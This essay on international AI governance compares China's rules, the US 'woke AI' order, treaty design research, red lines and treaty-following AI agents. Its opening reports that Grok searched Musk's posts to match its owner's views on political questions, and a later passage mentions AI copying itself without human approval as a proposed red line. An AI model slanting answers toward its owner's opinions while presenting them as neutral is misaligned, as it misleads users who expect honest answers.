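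Company owners can impose their views more directly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok said misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day's version named low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. The New York Times tested successive versions on 41 political questions and reported that by July xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

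That same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and the war in Gaza. xAI acknowledged this and said it had changed the model's instructions. It said the model had no opinion of its own, so it had looked for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to match the company's view. Musk says he wants Grok to be neutral and to seek the truth. He may well believe his changes achieve this, as most people who steer a model towards their own opinions probably think they are correcting an error.

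Authoritarian leaders would therefore write rules to suit themselves, but so would others. The biggest differences are how many people a self-serving rule binds and who can get rid of it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can remove it | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | All companies offering AI to the public in mainland China | The Communist Party's leaders | Foreign models, most of which are blocked there |
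| The Vatican's guidelines | People and offices in Vatican City | The pope | Use AI elsewhere |
| The US order on "woke AI" | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | The president, Congress or the courts | Sell to other customers |
| xAI's instructions to Grok | Grok and the people who use it | xAI and its owner | Use another chatbot |

Musk faces fewer formal checks over Grok than Trump does over federal purchasing, because no court or parliament reviews a chatbot's opinions. But Grok's users can leave, and journalists can publish what they find. A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the public a model that doesn't follow the country's rules, and a Chinese newspaper could not campaign against those rules. Trump's order may also affect customers outside government, because a company might find it cheaper to give everyone the version it sells to the government.

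Outsiders can also defend against a censored model by retraining it, if its weights are public. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A worldwide ban on new open-weight models, such as Plan A would introduce after 2030, would remove this defence. People would then depend on choosing between companies in different countries, and a treaty that permitted only a few approved models would leave them little choice.

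A treaty would weaken the democratic checks too. A new American president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office, but changing a treaty takes the consent of other governments, including any that benefit from the clause being changed.

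## Can rules include such governments without serving them?

A treaty that excluded China or Saudi Arabia would leave that country free to build what the members had given up, but including them would give them a say in the wording. Russia's draft of the cybercrime convention shows what some governments would ask for.

Democracies cannot avoid the problem by staying away from the talks. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a global institution for AI, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* contrasts China's action plan from that month, which stressed inclusion and dialogue on standards, with an American plan for AI dominance published three days earlier. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, sees a "league of autocrats" filling the gaps the United States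 leaves when it doesn't participate, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

### Broad agreements and deep ones

Political scientists call an agreement broad if it has many members and deep if it demands a lot of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They warn that high compliance may mean very little, because governments can choose easy treaties, just as a school orchestra can rehearse less and still avoid mistakes by choosing easier music. The Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a plan against pollution by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

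Deeper treaties need heavier punishments because members have more to gain by cheating. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries agree to cut tariffs, and each punishes a breach by temporarily raising its own tariffs again. Two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Under an AI treaty, the equivalent punishment would be for the other members to resume building, which would come too late if the violator already had a superintelligence.

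The same three researchers argued in 1998 that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a shared limit. The sixth state's preferred limit will win. If only the five most willing states join, the third state's preferred limit will win, and it is stricter.

Gilligan (2004) replies in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this happens only because every member has to accept the same limit. In his model, states bargain over a separate limit for each member. In one of his examples, four of five states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would emit two.

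| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the next three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant fifth state makes the agreement deeper, because its cut benefits the other states so much that they will accept tighter limits on themselves. But the fifth state would be better off outside, benefiting from their cuts while making none of its own. Gilligan rules out this free-riding by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which he admits is a limitation.

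Gilligan's argument works for AI harms that add up, such as fraud and computer break-ins, because a looser rule for one reluctant government still reduces the total. The argument fails for a weakest-link harm, because a higher limit on training for one country would let that country build an AI that endangers everyone. Such a limit has to be the same for all members, and it can only be as strict as the most reluctant essential member will accept.

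The terms around the limit can still differ between countries. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten extra years to phase out most CFCs, and an AI treaty could vary who pays for inspections and who gets access to shared computers. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement gives some states more incentive than they need to comply. Separate deals avoid this waste, but negotiating many of them takes a lot of resources. An AI treaty might need only a few at first, because few countries make advanced chips or own many of them.

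Inspections may also deter fewer governments from joining than expected. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Promises of financial or technical help raised participation substantially. Bernauer and colleagues concede that the hardest problems may never have produced a treaty to study. Governments are also likely to guard a military AI laboratory more closely than the sites covered by environmental treaties.

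### Resentment of unequal rules

Unequal terms can bring a state into a treaty and later give it a reason to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States and Britain each. Japanese nationalists considered the ratio humiliating. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits by the end of 1936. It also wanted to dominate East Asia, so the ratio may have been more an excuse than a cause, but it helped the treaty's opponents win the argument in Tokyo. The favoured powers did not keep strictly to the rules either. Downs and colleagues note that two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

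The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn similar complaints because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India also bordered a nuclear-armed China, which would have given it a reason to test under any treaty. China itself had denounced the treaty in the 1960s, but joined in 1992 as one of the five privileged members.

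Most governments that resent the nuclear hierarchy have not built a bomb. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons. Resentment has weakened inspections more than it has spread nuclear weapons. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any additions to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not accepted the stronger inspection rules drawn up after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

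Better evidence that legitimacy itself affects compliance comes from individuals. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents and found that those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, even after he accounted for their fear of punishment. This is harder to test with states, because a government that finds a rule inconvenient will usually also call it unfair.

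Complaints about an AI hierarchy have already begun, including Khamenei's warning about a future AI agency. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

A treaty that the United States and China enforced on everyone else would invite more of these complaints. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote, argued that only major powers can impose sanctions unilaterally, so the legitimacy of such sanctions is "deeply suspect". A government thinking of buying smuggled chips could say it was resisting a cartel, and its neighbours might be slower to help stop it.

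### Prohibit a few acts and leave values alone

One way to include governments with incompatible values is to write rules that do not depend on values. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do, and to enforce those limits. The call leaves the list to governments, but its organisers gave examples, such as prohibiting AI from controlling nuclear launches, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, or copying itself without human approval. With the deadline weeks away, governments have not agreed on a binding list.

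Scientists from rival countries have found such a list easier to write. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

War on the Rocks, an American defence outlet, observes that words such as "responsibility", "security" and "rights" often mean different things across geopolitical divides. Governments that disagree about what these words mean can still recognise instructions for making nerve gas.

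The organisers' examples also include a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The ban would protect many people, but China and Iran would probably refuse it, so the drafters would have to choose between keeping it and getting those two countries to sign. If they dropped it, the treaty would not protect an Iranian woman when a camera identifies her without a headscarf. Governments willing to accept the ban could put it in a separate agreement.

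Narrow prohibitions also vary in how much they require governments and companies to change. Neither the United States nor China is known to want an AI in command of its nuclear weapons, so a ban would require little change from them, and even perfect compliance would be little evidence that it had restrained them. A ban on AI that improves itself would make companies abandon some of their most valuable research. Governments could fill a list with prohibitions that require little of them and announce that they had agreed on red lines.

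### Two sample rules

The wording of a rule can matter more than its aim. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to reduce oil pollution by limiting what tankers discharged at sea, where hardly anyone could see them do it. Discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. In 1978 governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which officials could check for in port. Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect, partly because ships could be detained, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

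The table compares a rule on AI that inspectors could check with one that governments could stretch.

| Question | "No training run above a stated size without inspection" | "No AI that endangers social stability" |
|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it? | Inspectors at declared data centres; hidden clusters are harder | Nobody, because each government decides what stability means |
| Who can abuse it? | Inspectors who spy, and leading countries that set the size to protect their lead | Any government with critics, at home or abroad |
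| Which governments could accept it? | Those willing to admit inspectors, whatever their politics | Most authoritarian ones, but few that protect free speech |

Suppose a Kenyan company releases a chatbot that explains how to organise a lawful strike, and a foreign government complains. Under the first rule, inspectors would ask how much compute the company used. If the limit was 10^25 FLOP and the company used 2 × 10^25 without an inspection, it broke the rule, whatever the chatbot says about strikes. Under the second rule, the foreign government could say that strikes endanger stability, Kenya could disagree, and no measurement would settle the dispute.

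The first rule still needs careful drafting. It has to define what counts as a single training run, because a company could otherwise train several smaller models below the limit and then merge them. It also has to specify the grounds on which inspectors may reject a model. If they could reject one for being "harmful", a government could use inspections to reintroduce the second rule. Inspectors would need a closed list of things to check, such as the size of the run, the security of the weights and a few dangerous abilities, with no authority over the model's political answers.

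Part of the second rule is worth saving. A forged warning of a chemical leak or a bank failure could cause panic anywhere. A ban on AI that impersonates emergency services would address some of this danger, and outsiders could tell whether anyone had broken it.

China could accept the first rule without changing anything its chatbots refuse to say. One participant in the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that a government that is behind may also have more reason to sign, since it would otherwise expect to lose the race. The leading government has less reason, and the Trump administration rejects global regulation anyway. North Korea would probably not admit inspectors on any terms. The rule can include a dictator without giving him new powers, but it does not protect his citizens, because he could train a powerful model, pass the inspection and use the model against them.

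### If the regulator answers to the ruler

*A Narrow Path*, one of the proposals to cap training, relies on national regulators that are independent enough of politics to shut down projects and dissolve companies. A critic who considered how the plan would work in China's political system objected that no Chinese regulator is that independent. National leaders, local officials and favoured companies can all pressure regulators there. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A city might protect a successful AI laboratory in the same way.

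The same critic replies that a treaty can ask Chinese regulators to be competent and open to checking, even if they are not independent. IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside nuclear agencies that answer to the government. If foreign inspectors can read a power meter or count the chips themselves, it matters less whom the local regulator obeys. But China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian sites to open to the IAEA. It has never had to admit inspectors to its weapons laboratories, so this is a weak precedent for inspecting a secret military AI project.

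Plan A would also do without a global regulator, so an autocrat would have no world authority to capture. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all members could check on one another. No government would have to adopt another's rules on speech. But each government would still decide whether to punish its own companies. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power changes. Plan A's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

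The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, proposes a looser arrangement. The United States and China would each reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and use talks to learn what precautions the other was taking. Carnegie advises the United States against copying China's approach, many parts of which conflict with American values on free speech. Neither country would have to serve the other's politics. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, though, the arrangement is shallow, because each government would do only what it already wanted to do.

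### Vetoes, expiry dates and revision

An AI treaty could require unanimity to add a prohibition, so that each member could veto rules that serve somebody else. If each member could also veto inspections, violators could protect themselves, as the consensus rule in MIRI's draft might allow. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem for challenge inspections, since its council can stop one only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. An AI treaty could likewise require a large majority to block an inspection, though a government with many secrets might then refuse to join.

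An expiry date gives weaker members a chance to renegotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons received new promises on disarmament but gave up the chance to withhold renewal later. Letting a limit on AI training lapse is more dangerous, because by then better algorithms may have made the forbidden AI much easier to build. The drafters could let the limit continue by default and make only the enforcers' powers expire.

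Drafters also have to let members update the rules without letting them extend the treaty to new subjects. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the voting members, including a majority of both the developing and the developed countries, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds all members. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the first procedure to lower the limit on training as algorithms improve. It could require a new treaty to regulate the content of models' output, which would prevent members from turning a rule about chips into one about opinions through a series of small votes.

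### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building a treaty's limits into the AI agents that governments use. Such an agent would normally obey its government's orders but refuse any action that broke a designated treaty. A spy agency's agent, for example, would refuse to attack a foreign power grid if the treaty protected power grids. Other governments might then need to check only how the agents worked, which could be less intrusive than monitoring every operation.

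The proposal does not cover agents that companies or criminals run. It also does little against a government that secretly trains another agent without the restriction, so the inspectors would still have to find the chips. Somebody also has to decide how an agent should read an ambiguous clause. The paper suggests that agents could apply the usual legal rules for interpreting treaties, or that a special tribunal could settle disputes.

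An obedient agent would also enforce a bad clause. If the treaty banned AI that endangers social stability, a government's agents might refuse to help dissidents abroad get around censorship. The paper's suggestions include a ban on AI support for coups against governments that are "democratically elected or simply incumbent". This wording would protect dictatorships as well as democracies. To protect only elected governments, drafters would have to define a genuine election, and unelected governments would take part in negotiating that definition.
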